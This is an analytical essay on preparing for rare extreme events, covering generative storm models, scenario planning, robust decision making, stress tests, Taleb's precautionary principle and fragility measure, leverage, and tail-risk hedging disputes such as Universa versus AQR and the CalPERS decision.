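Short rainfall records already cause expensive mistakes. In 2018 the American weather agency added Hurricane Harvey, which had flooded Houston the year before, to its data. Its estimate of the one-day rainfall expected once in a hundred years rose by more than three inches around the city, to about its previous estimate for once in five hundred years. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) trained a generative model, StormGen, on ten years of rain in the region. In one test they withheld the most extreme storms, including Harvey, and then gave the model the opening hours of each. For a typical withheld storm, about a third of the generated storms came within a factor of 1.25 of both the real duration and the real peak intensity. From a single hour of Harvey's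 rain, the model generated storms lasting between 32 and 96 hours, compared with 71 hours in the actual record.

This result is consistent with the cyclone experiment because the tasks differ. The researchers told StormGen to produce an extreme storm, whereas FourCastNet had to forecast one without being told it was coming. Tsao and colleagues count the generated storms as scenarios, not as extra years of data. Engineers can use generated storms like Harvey to see which drains would overflow, but these storms add no evidence about how often a storm like Harvey happens.

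### How far a theory reaches

The physics-based models have an advantage with unprecedented storms because the laws of motion and heat hold even for a cyclone stronger than any on record. The models apply those laws only approximately, on a coarse grid, which is why learned models can still beat them on many extremes. Banks calculating value at risk had no comparable laws to use. Their models described how prices had moved without explaining why, so they gave banks no basis for predicting what would happen next when the market changed.

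Some rules in finance do hold in any decade. A company with $75 of loans for every dollar of capital becomes insolvent after a small loss, which is why Taleb could warn about Fannie Mae without a forecast. But no such rule determines when lenders will lose confidence, and if people discovered one, they would change their behavior. Epidemics fall between finance and weather. Infections multiply whatever the pathogen, so the case for acting early against COVID-19 did not depend on data about that virus. But no theory could predict when a new virus would appear or how people would respond to it.

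Without a theory, people can still learn from similar events elsewhere, as FourCastNet did with cyclones in another ocean. American house prices had not fallen nationwide in the decades that most lenders studied, but Japan's property market had collapsed in the 1990s, and Sweden and Finland had suffered banking crises after property booms. It is hard to decide which events are similar enough to learn from. FourCastNet's training data included many storms outside the tropics with very low pressure, but these did not help because a different mechanism had produced them. An American banker who dismissed Japan as a special case in 2006 was also judging mechanisms, and more American data could not have shown whether that judgment was right.

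## Planning for surprises and containing the damage

In 2006, an American bank could have estimated its losses from a nationwide fall in house prices without knowing whether one would happen. Planners who lack a reliable forecast can estimate the effects of many possible events in the same way. Engineers and regulators can also limit how far damage spreads, which requires knowing even less about what will cause it.

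### Shell's scenarios

Scenario planning means writing several contrasting accounts of the future and checking decisions against all of them. The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell made the method famous. In *Scenarios*, Pierre Wack (1985) describes how he and his colleagues developed it there in the early 1970s, after concluding that forecasts tend to fail when managers most need them.

Their first attempt taught managers little. Its four scenarios combined the possible answers to whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would open up its oil market, which everyone already knew were open questions. Wack then began to look for what he called predetermined elements, the future consequences of events that have already happened. For example, after heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, anyone who knows the river can work out when the water will reach each town downstream.

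Demand for Middle Eastern oil was rising fast. Wack's team found no exporting country that had both ample reserves and ample use for more money, so the countries with the most oil would do better to leave some of it in the ground. The team's main scenarios of 1972 therefore included a supply disruption and a steep price rise in 1975. For managers who doubted this, Wack wrote another scenario in which supply kept up with demand, and showed that it required three miracles. Explorers had to make large discoveries in every oil region at once, exporters had to drain their reserves whenever customers asked, and no war or accident could require spare capacity. Shell's own staff gave a 30 per cent chance of finding enough oil in any one region. If there were five regions with independent prospects, the chance of success in all of them would be about 1 in 400.

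Shell's scenario predicted the oil shock of autumn 1973 well, apart from its date, although an article in Harvard Business Review (2013) argues that the company's scenarios were never really about predicting the future. Wack's team made the prediction by studying what the exporters wanted, which past prices could not have shown, so the shock was a grey swan for them.

Predicting the disruption was not enough to make Shell prepare. Wack reports that no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios. He concluded that scenarios have to change how managers think the world works. The following year he added two in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late, so that managers could see how much they would regret preparing too early. His account is candid, but it covers only one company and he ran the project himself, and nobody has a comparable list of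 firms whose scenarios misled them.

### Testing a plan in hundreds of futures

A handful of scenarios leaves most possible futures unexamined. Robust decision making, a method from the research organisation RAND, uses a computer to test a plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe it as running the usual analysis backward. Analysts start with a plan and look for the futures in which it fails, instead of predicting the future and choosing the best plan for it. The method is meant for "deep uncertainty", where people do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities of events or the right model of what their actions will cause.

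Their main example is a water supplier in Southern California, the Inland Empire Utilities Agency. In 2005 it planned to meet growing demand by using 75 per cent more groundwater and 600 per cent more recycled water. The plan took no account of climate change, so in 2007 RAND helped the agency test it in four steps:

1. The agency and its constituents agreed on their goals, options and main uncertainties. They decided that the plan would fail if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, came to at least 20 per cent more than the original best estimate.
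2. Analysts ran the plan to 2030 in 200 futures, each with different assumptions about the climate, the cost of imported water and other uncertain quantities. It failed in about 120.
3. They searched the failures for what they had in common. Three conditions had to occur together: at least 10 per cent less rain and snow, at least 3 per cent less water seeping into the aquifers, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than the agency expected.
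4. They revised the plan and ran it again.

In one revision, the agency would begin as before but check every five years whether the gap between supply and demand had passed a set limit, and act if it had. That alone cut the failures to about 30. The agency chose to add more recycling and more storage of water from wet years, which cut failures to 25. Making every improvement immediately would have removed nearly all the failures but been the hardest option to carry out.

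So most of the gain came from committing to check again and respond. Checking every five years works for water because aquifers and populations change slowly enough for the trend to show, but it would not help against a disaster that begins and ends between two checks.

The analysts chose the 200 futures to cover a wide range of conditions, and a different choice would have given a different count, so the 120 failures do not mean that the plan had a 60 per cent chance of failing. Leaving out the probabilities had a political advantage, since even people who doubted climate change could support the revised plan. But when a safeguard is expensive, someone still has to judge whether the futures in which it is needed are likely enough to justify the cost, which is the kind of judgment Tetlock wants people to state openly.

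The Bureau of Reclamation has applied the method on a larger scale to the Colorado River, which supplies seven American states. The states' rules for sharing the river were due to expire at the end of 2026. According to the bureau's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026), it ran each proposed set of rules through 1,200 futures, combining 400 sequences of river flow with three starting levels for the reservoirs. It then searched for the kind of drought that would make each proposal fail. Under one proposal, Lake Powell would probably fall below 3,500 feet if the river carried less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year on average over ten years. That level is ten feet above the lowest at which the lake's dam can generate power. The river averaged 11.8 million acre-feet a year from 2012 to 2021, so officials could see, without using any probabilities, that a repeat of those years would make the proposal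 fail.

Planners on the Colorado River could not find a plan that worked in every future. The Bureau of Reclamation warns in its *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations DEIS* (2026) that in the driest futures even unprecedented cuts may not stabilise the reservoirs. Some experts quoted in Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don't go far enough* thought that the flow estimates still made too little allowance for scarcity. In June, Myskow (2026) reported in *Feds Will Soon Impose New Framework on Colorado River* that the states were deadlocked during the river's worst water year on record. In August the Interior Department (2026) adopted a broad framework for ten years, with operating guidelines for only the first two. That leaves room to adapt, but people still have to decide who should go without water, even if a computer model shows when it will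 run short.

### Stress tests and the surprises nobody imagined

In a bank stress test, a regulator describes a crisis, such as a deep recession in which house prices fall by a third, and the bank or regulator calculates whether the bank would survive. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of loans and $8 billion of capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. If the crisis wiped out 5 per cent of the loans, the bank would have $3 billion of capital against $95 billion of loans, or about 3.2 per cent. If the required minimum is 4.5 per cent, the bank must raise more capital or pay out less to shareholders. Unlike value at risk, the test shows what an extreme loss would do to the bank, and the regulator doesn't have to estimate how likely the crisis is.

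In the Federal Reserve working paper *Black Swans and Financial Stability*, Barth and Schreft (2025) credit stress tests and the other reforms made after 2008 with reducing the financial damage from COVID-19. But the reforms did not prevent the crisis among British pension funds in 2022 or the runs on American regional banks in 2023. Silicon Valley Bank, the first of those banks to fail in a run, had lost money on bonds because interest rates rose. The Federal Reserve's main stress test scenario in 2022 combined a recession with very low interest rates, and the bank was not yet due to take the test in any case.

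Planners prepare for the surprises they can imagine, but a different kind may ruin them. Defenders of planning can reply that many preparations also work against dangers nobody had in mind. The capital that banks built up because of a housing crash later absorbed losses in the COVID-19 pandemic, and Taiwan's experience of SARS helped it respond quickly to the new virus.

This reply is right when different causes have similar consequences. A bank's capital absorbs losses from any source, but it does not provide cash when depositors all withdraw their money at once. A disaster can also disable the preparations for it. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators. A planner who could not foresee the tsunami might still have noticed that a single flood could disable all the generators in a basement.

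### Swans, ducks and the cliff

Barth and Schreft think that policy should stop relying on foresight for the worst surprises. They sort events by how large their effects are and how well people understood them beforehand:

| Class | Understanding beforehand | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
| Black swan | Outside experience, so existing models are badly wrong | The 2008 crisis, COVID-19, the attacks of September 11 |
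| Grey swan | Known to be possible, but with unknown probabilities | The 1987 crash, the collapse of Long-Term Capital Management, Chernobyl |
| White swan | Understood well enough to estimate its probability | The Asian financial crisis of 1997, Fukushima |
| Duck | Any, because the effects are small or local | Seasonal flu, a default by a country that often defaults |

A type of event can change class. After the first financial crisis, people knew such crises could happen, so later ones were grey swans. Some kinds became white swans once people had enough experience with them.

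Taleb's definition depends on the observer, and Barth and Schreft want one that does not. They do not quite achieve this, because they replace the individual observer with common wisdom. They classify past events by how people responded, including the news coverage, the new laws and the size of the government's intervention. These signs measure the size of a disaster at least as well as they measure surprise. A pandemic that everyone had predicted would also lead to emergency laws and months of news coverage. COVID-19 is a black swan by this test, although Barth and Schreft acknowledge that experts had long warned of a global pandemic.

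Their advice does not depend on the labels. They define resilience as the ability to take a shock without damage that threatens the system's survival, and they call the point of no return the cliff. Markets will not keep the financial system far enough from it, they argue, because nobody can set a price on an event that nobody has thought of, and because a firm that makes itself safer bears the full cost while others share the benefit. Governments should therefore adopt policies that adapt to changing conditions, apply to nearly everyone and protect the system as a whole. They propose three kinds:

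- Automatic stabilisers, which act by rule without waiting for officials to recognise a crisis. Unemployment insurance, for example, pays out more in a slump.
- Buffers, which firms fill in good times and use in bad ones. Every company with limited liability would put aside 1 per cent of its profits, rising by one percentage point in each profitable year up to a limit.
- Backstops, such as emergency lending by a central bank, for when the other two are not enough.

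The wide coverage matters because risk moves to where the rules are weakest. Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook, in *Reflections on financial stability*, recalled a warning that tighter bank rules would push some activities to lenders outside the banking system. A buffer that only banks must hold would also push some activities to those lenders.

Somebody still has to choose what triggers an automatic rule. Barth and Schreft suggest watching for rapid growth in profits or trading, which preceded several crises, but a new kind of crisis may not begin that way. They also worry too little about backstops, because they think it far-fetched that firms would take on systemic risk in the hope of a rescue. But a firm can benefit from an expected rescue without planning on one. Investors lent cheaply to Fannie Mae because they expected the government to rescue it, and the cheap loans helped it grow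 until its failure threatened the whole mortgage market.

### Limits, barriers and pauses

A large shock usually does more harm than many small ones that add up to the same size. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) point out in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that a fall from ten metres injures a person far more than ten falls from one metre. Anything that has lasted must be able to absorb small shocks, or they would have worn it out by now. This is a reason to limit the size of institutions. If ten small banks fail in different years, other banks can take over their customers each time, but if one bank ten times as large fails, no other bank may be able to take over its customers.

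Barriers keep one failure from causing the next. Suppose ten warehouses each have a 1 per cent chance of catching fire each year. If they stand wall to wall and any fire spreads to all of them, the owner has a 9.6 per cent chance of losing everything in a year. With firebreaks between them, the owner still has a 9.6 per cent chance of at least one fire, but should expect to lose one warehouse per decade on average instead of nearly ten. The owner can build firebreaks without predicting whether lightning or a cigarette will start a fire. Engineers call this modular design, which means the parts of a system can fail separately. Taleb and colleagues see the same protection in nature, where oceans, deserts and mountains stop most disturbances from spreading around the planet, and they worry that trade and travel have removed much of it.

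Separation has drawbacks, because the links that spread harm also carry help. A town that doesn't trade with its neighbours may starve after a bad harvest because it can't buy grain from them. Barriers also fail against a shock that reaches every part at once. Two banks that never lend to each other can still both stop working if they rent their software from the same supplier, and Barth and Schreft see this kind of shared dependence growing throughout finance. An owner who wants ten warehouses to fail separately has to check for shared suppliers and wiring as well as how far apart the buildings are.

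American exchanges introduced trading halts after the crash of 1987. When the S&P 500 falls 7 or 13 per cent in a day, trading normally stops for 15 minutes, and at 20 per cent it stops until the next day. The pause gives people time to find out what has happened and to raise cash, so that forced sales do not set off more forced sales. It cannot help if the bad news is real. Exchanges halted trading on four days in March 2020, and on three of them the index still closed below the level that had triggered the halt.

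A badly designed safeguard can make things worse. In January 2016 China began to pause trading when its main index fell 5 per cent and to close the market for the day at 7 per cent. The two limits were so close together that after a pause, investors hurried to sell before the second limit closed the market. The market closed early twice in four days, and the regulator then withdrew the rule.

### Ruin and the burden of proof

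Taleb and colleagues propose a strict precautionary principle only for harm that is both systemic, meaning that it spreads through a whole society or ecosystem, and irreversible. Under this principle, if an action may cause severe harm of this kind to the public, nobody should take it until its proponents have shown with near-certainty that it is safe. Taleb and colleagues leave all other risks to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, including those of small-scale nuclear power, because an accident could poison a region but not the planet.

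Their reasoning rests on what happens when people take a risk of ruin repeatedly. If the chance of ruin in any year is p, and stays the same, the chance of surviving n years is

P(survival) = (1 − p)^n

If a civilisation has a 0.1 per cent chance of being destroyed each year, it has a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century, a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000. A risk that seems small to each generation will almost certainly destroy one of them eventually. Ordinary losses are different because recovery is possible, just as a gambler can keep playing unless he loses all his money.

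The formula assumes that the risk never shrinks. If the yearly chance starts at 0.1 per cent but falls by a hundredth each year, as people learn to manage it, the chance of surviving for ever is about 90 per cent. A small risk taken only once also stays small. Taleb and colleagues answer that someone who accepts one small risk of ruin has no reason to refuse the next. That is a good argument for limiting the total risk, but they recommend a different rule, which is to treat every such risk "as if it were inevitable".

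They add that ruin is permanent, so its harm is infinite, and no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it. This argument would rule out almost every policy, and doing nothing as well, because hardly any option has exactly zero chance of contributing to human extinction. If every option has infinite expected harm, the calculation cannot rank them. The sensible response is to choose the option with the lowest chance of ruin, but that requires the rough probabilities that the principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

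### GM crops and the Large Hadron Collider

Critics object that such a principle lets anyone with a frightening enough story veto a technology. Taleb and colleagues partly answer this by excluding stories about local harm. They set aside the risk of crossing the road, as they do car accidents, and point out that the Loch Ness monster, if it existed, could harm only visitors to the lake. But someone could still use a story about the end of the world to veto a technology.

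Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth, which would have been a systemic and irreversible harm. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have been causing collisions at least as energetic for billions of years, on the Earth and on dense stars that still exist. Taleb and colleagues accept this kind of evidence, since they argue that nature has survived trillions of variations over three billion years. But the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than they suggest, because nobody would be left to count the variations on a planet where life had ended. Taleb elsewhere calls this problem silent evidence. It doesn't affect the evidence from dense stars, because astronomers would still be here to notice if those stars were missing.

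The collider therefore passes, but only because physicists could show that it did nothing new. Taleb and colleagues play down this kind of expertise. They argue that a student of risk need not be a biologist to judge GM crops, just as an expert on roulette need not be a carpenter. But a carpenter may be the person who can tell whether the wheel is crooked, and a biologist may likewise be the person who can tell whether GM crops do anything new.

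Taleb and his co-authors use GM crops as their main example. They argue that modified genes can spread to wild plants and cannot then be removed, and that almost everyone eats the products. By 2014 about 90 per cent of American maize was genetically modified. They say that a harmful variety from traditional breeding dies out locally before it can spread, whereas genetic engineers make large changes that farmers plant across whole continents within a few years.

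This shows that the crops could spread, but a gene can spread everywhere without doing much harm, and Taleb and colleagues describe no path from a maize field to irreversible global ruin. They say they do not need one, because the harm may come from something nobody has thought of. That reasoning would justify a veto on almost anything that spreads. Their argument about diet would also apply to a vaccine given to billions of people, which exposes most of humanity to one product, yet they exempt vaccines as lacking systemic risk. Their warning against planting a single variety over huge areas is more convincing. But that danger does not depend on genetic engineering, as their own example of the Irish potato famine shows, and farmers can reduce it by growing a mixture of varieties.

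The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 2003 that precaution can forbid every choice, because refusing a technology also carries risks. Supporters of GM crops point to hunger, and to "golden rice", which scientists engineered to supply vitamin A to people who lack it. Taleb and colleagues call the famine argument deceitful and compare it to urging the poor to play Russian roulette. They say that bad policy causes most hunger, that America burns over 40 per cent of its maize as fuel, and that other foods can supply the vitamin. If so, the rice offers less benefit than its supporters claim. But the roulette comparison assumes that GM crops could cause a catastrophe, which is the point in dispute. Blindness from a lack of vitamin A is a known and irreversible harm, yet under their precautionary principle no number of blind children could outweigh a suspected risk to the whole system.

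Taleb and colleagues also distrust new measures to prevent disasters, because these may create systemic risks of their own. They prefer to remove the cause of the threat. The travel restrictions that three of them urged in January 2020 fit this preference, since they cut connections and were easy to reverse. The preference doesn't help against an asteroid, because there is no human activity to stop and doing nothing may lead to ruin.

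The precautionary principle makes most sense when someone can explain how a thing would spread and why nobody could reverse the spread. A gene drive, an engineered gene that passes to nearly all of an animal's offspring, could spread from a few released mosquitoes through a whole wild population. It is therefore reasonable to demand strong evidence of safety before the first release. A crop that cannot breed with wild plants, and that farmers can stop sowing next year, needs much less evidence.

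## Robustness and antifragility, and what protection costs

Taleb reserves the precautionary principle for systemic and irreversible harm. For other dangers in the fourth quadrant, he advises people to change their exposure, meaning how much they gain or lose as an event grows larger, rather than the event's probability. In his 2008 essay, Taleb wrote, "If you are leveraged, errors blow you up." Even a slightly wrong forecast can ruin a heavily indebted investor who, without debt, could survive a badly wrong one.

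### Harm that accelerates

A coffee cup survives thousands of small knocks and then breaks the first time it falls off the table. Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, build their definition of fragility on this pattern, in which harm grows faster than the shock that causes it. Suppose the harm is the square of the shock. A steady shock of 5 a day costs 25 a day. Shocks that alternate between 0 and 10 also average 5, but they cost 0 one day and 100 the next, which averages 50. For this kind of harm,

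average harm = (average shock)² + variance of the shocks

so here variation alone doubles the cost. If harm were simply five times the shock, both patterns would cost 25. If the square were a gain instead of a loss, variation would double the gain.

Something is fragile if variation harms it in this way, and robust if even large shocks do it little harm. It is antifragile if it gains on balance from shocks and variation, up to some limit. Antifragility takes more than large gains, because the losses must also stay small. Taleb and Douady therefore sort exposures by both:

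| Class | Possible losses | Possible gains | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile | Large | Small | Selling insurance against a crash |
| Fragile | Large | Large | Buying shares in start-ups with borrowed money |
| Robust | Small | Small | Owning a fully insured house |
| Antifragile | Small | Large | Paying for many cheap experiments, any of which may succeed |

Their formal definition starts from a breaking point K, below which an outcome counts as a disaster:

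ξ(K) = ∫ (Ω − x) f(x) dx, with x running from −∞ to K

fragility = dξ(K)/ds

Here x is an outcome such as a bank's annual result, f is its probability distribution, and Ω is the centre of that distribution. The term s, which measures ordinary downward variation, is the same integral taken up to Ω. Fragility is therefore the rate at which expected losses in the disaster zone rise as downward variation increases. Calculating it requires f, which Taleb says nobody knows in the fourth quadrant. But he and Douady prove that, under certain conditions, an exposure is fragile when its harm accelerates, and people can check for acceleration without knowing f.

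To do so, they calculate the harm h at some level of stress p, then at a level higher by Δ and a level lower by Δ:

excess harm = [h(p + Δ) + h(p − Δ)]/2 − h(p)

In Taleb and Douady's example, a government expects 9 per cent unemployment and a budget deficit of 200 billion. The deficit would be 75 billion at 8 per cent unemployment and 550 billion at 10 per cent. If unemployment is equally likely to be a point higher or lower than expected, the average deficit is 312.5 billion, which is 112.5 billion more than the official forecast. A positive difference like this means that harm accelerates. They would also ask a bank that has tested itself against a 15 per cent fall in share prices to repeat the test at 10 and 20 per cent. An airport could compare travel times with 10 per cent more and 10 per cent fewer passengers.

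A government can see that an extra point of unemployment would cost it far more than one point less would save, without knowing how likely either is. If each further increase does more harm than the last over the whole range, greater variation around the same average raises expected harm under any probability distribution, and the probabilities affect only the size of the rise. Taleb and Douady compare this to measuring a child with an inaccurate ruler, which gives the wrong height but still shows whether the child is growing.

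### What the test can miss

The test doesn't require anyone to estimate probabilities, but someone still has to estimate the harm. UBS treated its mortgage securities as fully hedged before 2008, so its figures would have shown little extra harm however large a fall in house prices it tested. Taleb and Douady cite Dexia, a bank that got into trouble days after passing a stress test, as proof that such tests fail. Three stress tests based on the same wrong accounts could also have failed. Taleb and Douady concede that their method cannot detect a variable that the model leaves out, so it would have missed the risk from the casino's tiger.

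The answer also depends on where one sets the breaking point. A river wall ten metres high holds back seven, eight or nine metres of water, so a test at those levels would find no acceleration in damage. Taleb and Douady advise testing larger and larger changes, which would eventually exceed the wall's height. But someone must decide when to stop, which requires judging which floods are worth considering.

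They claim that the method outperforms stress tests and value at risk, but they do not report testing it on institutions that later failed or survived. The method is best seen as a low-effort addition to a stress test, useful where people understand the harm much better than the odds.

### Spare capacity, debt and the barbell

The rules at the end of Taleb's 2008 essay begin with redundancy, or keeping more capacity than a normal day requires. On one day in August 2007, he writes, Goldman Sachs handled 24 times its usual volume of transactions, and he asks whether 29 times would have brought the system down. He compares spare capacity to an option, since the owner pays for it constantly but benefits only during a surge. A company that keeps such reserves looks less efficient than its rivals in quiet years, and Taleb blames pressure to please stock analysts for companies' decisions to cut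 them.

Low debt has the same effect as a reserve. In *Ten Principles for a Black-Swan-Robust World*, first published in the *Financial Times* in April 2009, Taleb contrasts the mild aftermath of the share bubble of 2000 with the "vicious" effects of debt bubbles. Two bubbles are not much evidence, but the mechanism is clear. When shares halve in value, the shareholder bears the loss, whereas a borrower who cannot repay passes the loss to a lender, who may then default as well. Taleb wants governments to convert debts into shares, and wants fragile institutions to fail early, while they are still small.

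Debt also makes variation more expensive, by an amount that grows as a square. Suppose shares return μ a year more than the cost of borrowing, with a standard deviation of σ, and an investor holds L dollars of shares for each dollar of their own. Over the long run, their wealth grows faster than the interest rate by roughly

g = Lμ − L²σ²/2

With a μ of 6 per cent and a σ of 20 per cent, this gives:

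| Shares per dollar of own money | Average yearly return | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 6% | 4% |
| $1.50 | 9% | 4.5% |
| $2 | 12% | 4% |
| $3 | 18% | 0% |
| $4 | 24% | −8% |

Beyond $1.50, more borrowing raises the average return but lowers growth, because each loss leaves less money to recover with. The formula assumes that prices move smoothly. Between 19 February and 23 March 2020, American shares fell 34 per cent, which would have wiped out an investor with $3 of shares per dollar who did not sell on the way down. Aaron Brown, who once worked for the investment firm AQR, is a critic of Taleb's but agrees with him here. In *Hedge fund's 439% return should have been the warning*, Brown (2026) writes that there is a mathematical limit to how fast a portfolio can compound, and that fortunes depend more on how investors structure a trade, including its size and leverage, than on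 whether they are right.

Investors can also cap their losses directly with what Taleb calls a barbell, putting most of their money in something very safe and the rest in something very speculative, with nothing in between. Taleb and Douady give the example of 80 per cent in safe securities. Someone with $100,000 might put $80,000 in short-term government debt and $1,000 in each of twenty start-ups. If every start-up fails, the investor loses $20,000, however wrong they were about the odds. If one grows a hundredfold and the other nineteen fail, the investor gains $80,000.

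A barbell limits the loss from each round of speculative bets, but repeated losses add up. If the start-ups all fail each year and the investor restores the 80/20 split each time, only about a third of the money remains after five years. The strategy also depends on the safe part being safe, and before 2008 many investors wrongly believed that highly rated mortgage securities were. A small maximum loss also doesn't make the speculative part a good purchase. Lottery tickets have limited losses and enormous possible gains, but most buyers lose money because the price is too high.

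### How a tail hedge works

Investors who want to keep most of their money in shares can buy protection against a crash. A put option gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price until a given date. Suppose a pension fund owns $1 billion of shares and pays $5 million for the right to sell them for $700 million at the end of the year. These are its results:

| Change in share prices | Without the puts | With the puts |
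|---|---|---|
| Rise of 10% | +$100 million | +$95 million |
| Fall of 20% | −$200 million | −$205 million |
| Fall of 50% | −$500 million | −$305 million |
| Fall of 70% | −$700 million | −$305 million |

If the seller of the puts can pay, the fund cannot lose more than $305 million, however likely a crash is. But whether the puts are worth their price depends on how often crashes happen. If share prices fall by half once in 40 years and the puts never pay out otherwise, the fund gets back exactly what it paid for them. If such a fall comes once in 20 years, the fund gains $5 million a year on average, and if it comes once in 80 years, the fund loses $2.5 million a year. No record of share prices is long enough to show which of these rates is right.

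A hedge can help a portfolio even if it loses money on its own, because it reduces large losses, which are harder to recover from. A fund that loses 50 per cent needs a gain of 100 per cent to recover, compared with 44 per cent after a loss of 30.5 per cent. A hedged fund also has cash when shares are cheap, and can hold more shares in the first place.

### Universa and AQR

Universa Investments, a hedge fund firm that Mark Spitznagel founded and Taleb advises, sells this kind of protection. Press reports put its 2008 return at over 100 per cent, and in an April 2020 letter to clients the firm reported a gain of 3,612 per cent for March alone. Such percentages are a poor measure of how a hedged investor's wealth changed. As Brown pointed out that year, a homeowner who pays $100 a month to insure a $250,000 house makes a "return" of 249,900 per cent in the month it burns down, but the payout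 only offsets the loss of the house.

*Empirical Support for Tail Risk Strategies* (Advisor Perspectives, 2020) also quotes Universa's figures for a whole portfolio with 3.33 per cent in its fund and the rest in an index of American shares. The portfolio gained 0.4 per cent in March 2020, when the index lost 12.4 per cent, and it had earned 11.5 per cent a year since March 2008, against 7.9 per cent for the index. If 3.33 per cent of the portfolio had earned 3,612 per cent in March, the portfolio would have more than doubled. A return of about 370 per cent on the hedge would have produced the reported gain, so the 3,612 per cent must be calculated on a much smaller sum.

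Michael Edesess, who wrote the article, had no access to Universa's trades, so he tested a similar strategy on historical option prices. Each January he put 3.33 per cent of the portfolio into two-year puts that would pay out only if shares fell by about 60 per cent, although their market price would jump well before that. The table compares the results with shares alone and with a mix of 60 per cent shares and 40 per cent bonds:

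| Period | Shares with puts | Shares alone | Shares and bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2006 to December 2019, per year | 8.9% | 9.1% | 7.4% |
| January 2006 to May 2020, per year | 9.4% | 8.2% | 7.0% |
| November 2007 to February 2009, total | −31.8% | −52.2% | −33.3% |
| February to March 2020, total | +13.5% | −20.9% | −12.3% |

Edesess concludes that Taleb was right and his critics were wrong. But by December 2019, the puts had slightly reduced the return from shares over fourteen years, though they had made losses in the 2008 crisis much smaller. The advantage in return came in the next few months. Edesess also chose these puts partly because they would have matched Universa's reported return in 2020, so their success that year is not independent evidence. He warns that few people trade such options and that the strategy would work less well if many investors copied it.

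The critics he had in mind worked at AQR, whose co-founder Cliff Asness exchanged insults with Taleb on Twitter in May 2020. AQR's *Portfolio Protection?* (2020) argues that the hedges with the largest gains in a crash will, in good times, probably lose most or all of the money put into them, "perhaps many times over". It adds that investors should worry more about losses that build up over years, which options protect against less well. AQR, like Taleb's side, had a commercial interest in the dispute. It sells a rival form of protection called trend-following, which means buying whatever has been rising and selling or betting against whatever has been falling. According to Bloomberg's *Black Swan Author Spars With Quant Legend Over Tail Risk Hedges* (2020), Asness said that AQR also ran a tail-risk product, which was "way up" that year.

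AQR also tested a different kind of insurance from Universa's. *Tail Risk Hedging* (2020) favoured trend-following over puts, but Edesess points out that it concentrated on one-month puts only 5 per cent below the market price, and tested none more than 20 per cent below it. Puts close to the market price cost much more because they pay out more often. AQR's results are good evidence against that kind of insurance, but much weaker evidence about Universa's.

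The most extensive recent study has the same limitation. *The Best Defensive Strategies* (Baltussen, Martens and van der Linden, 2026) covers more than 220 years of market history and finds puts and gold less effective than trend-following and several other defences, but its evidence on puts begins only in 1986. Powell (2026), in *Portfolio insurance*, reports that monthly puts with strike prices 5 per cent below the market lost 2.5 per cent a year up to 2021, with all the strategies scaled to the same volatility. The puts gained 13.7 per cent in total during falls of more than 20 per cent. Trend-following gained 19.3 per cent on average in the eight worst periods since 1800. These results leave out trading costs, and the study's researchers work for Robeco and Northern Trust, which sell related products.

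Monthly puts also fail in a slow decline. If shares fall 4 per cent every month for a year, they lose 39 per cent in total, but a put 5 per cent below each month's starting price never pays out. Trend-following has the opposite weakness. Noguer i Alonso and Al-Fallouji (2026), in *Tail Risk Management with Puts and Trend Following*, model a trader who follows a weighted sum M of past returns and bets against the market once M falls below zero. If prices then fall steadily at a rate c, and old returns fade from the sum at a rate γ, the trader changes sides after a time

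t = (1/γ) · ln(1 + γM/c)

With an M of 10 per cent, a fall of 4 per cent a month and a γ of one-sixth per month, this takes about two months, by which time the market has lost about 8 per cent. A crash that lasts a day can be over before the trader reacts. In simulations, a mixture of puts and trend-following reduced the worst losses more than either did alone, but the best mixture depended on the assumptions. Investors who choose between the two are therefore betting on how the next crash will unfold, even if they don't forecast when it will happen.

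Some asset managers have defended puts. A put includes a bet against shares, which loses money on average because shares tend to rise. Dubach (2026), in *Long Volatility Premium*, describes a 2025 study in which the investment firm One River added enough shares to cancel this bet before judging the hedge. This is a fair way to treat a hedge that lets investors own more shares, but because One River manages money, its study needs independent checking, particularly of its trading costs. Goldman Sachs Asset Management, also an interested party, estimates that a hedge that works half the time and breaks even lets an investor hold about 1.5 per cent more in shares, which adds only 0.07 percentage points a year to growth.

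Tetlock and colleagues challenged Taleb to be open about how his hedging strategies had performed. Taleb and colleagues replied in 2023 that audited returns were available to qualified investors, and that a single track record cannot support a general claim. The second point is correct for a strategy whose results depend on a few crashes, but it also means that Universa's gains in 2008 and 2020 cannot establish that tail hedges pay for themselves.

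### CalPERS cancels its insurance

CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees and the largest in the United States, began buying tail hedges from Universa and a smaller firm, LongTail Alpha, in 2017. In August 2019 a consultant reminded its investment committee that the hedges would do badly in normal markets but might one day be up 1,000 per cent. According to Financial Advisor's *CalPERS Forfeited a $1 Billion Payday by Scrapping Market Hedge*, the fund gave Universa notice that October and had no position left by January 2020, weeks before that year's market crash. People familiar with the decision said the position would have paid more than $1 billion.

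In April 2020, at CalPERS's *Investment Committee Open Session* (2020), chief investment officer Ben Meng defended his decision to drop the hedge. He said that such hedges cost 3 to 5 per cent of the amount they protect, more than half of the 6 to 7 per cent that the fund expected to earn on shares. Financial Advisor reports that the Universa hedge protected about $5 billion of shares at its peak, so his rate implies a cost of $150 million to $250 million a year. Both hedges together reportedly cost a similar amount in the year to June 2019, about $140 million by the outlet's figures and roughly $245 million by Meng's. At that price, the fund would have needed a $1 billion payout every four to seven years to break even. Crashes as sudden as the one in 2020 have been rarer than that, so dropping the hedge may have been reasonable, though the timing was very unlucky.

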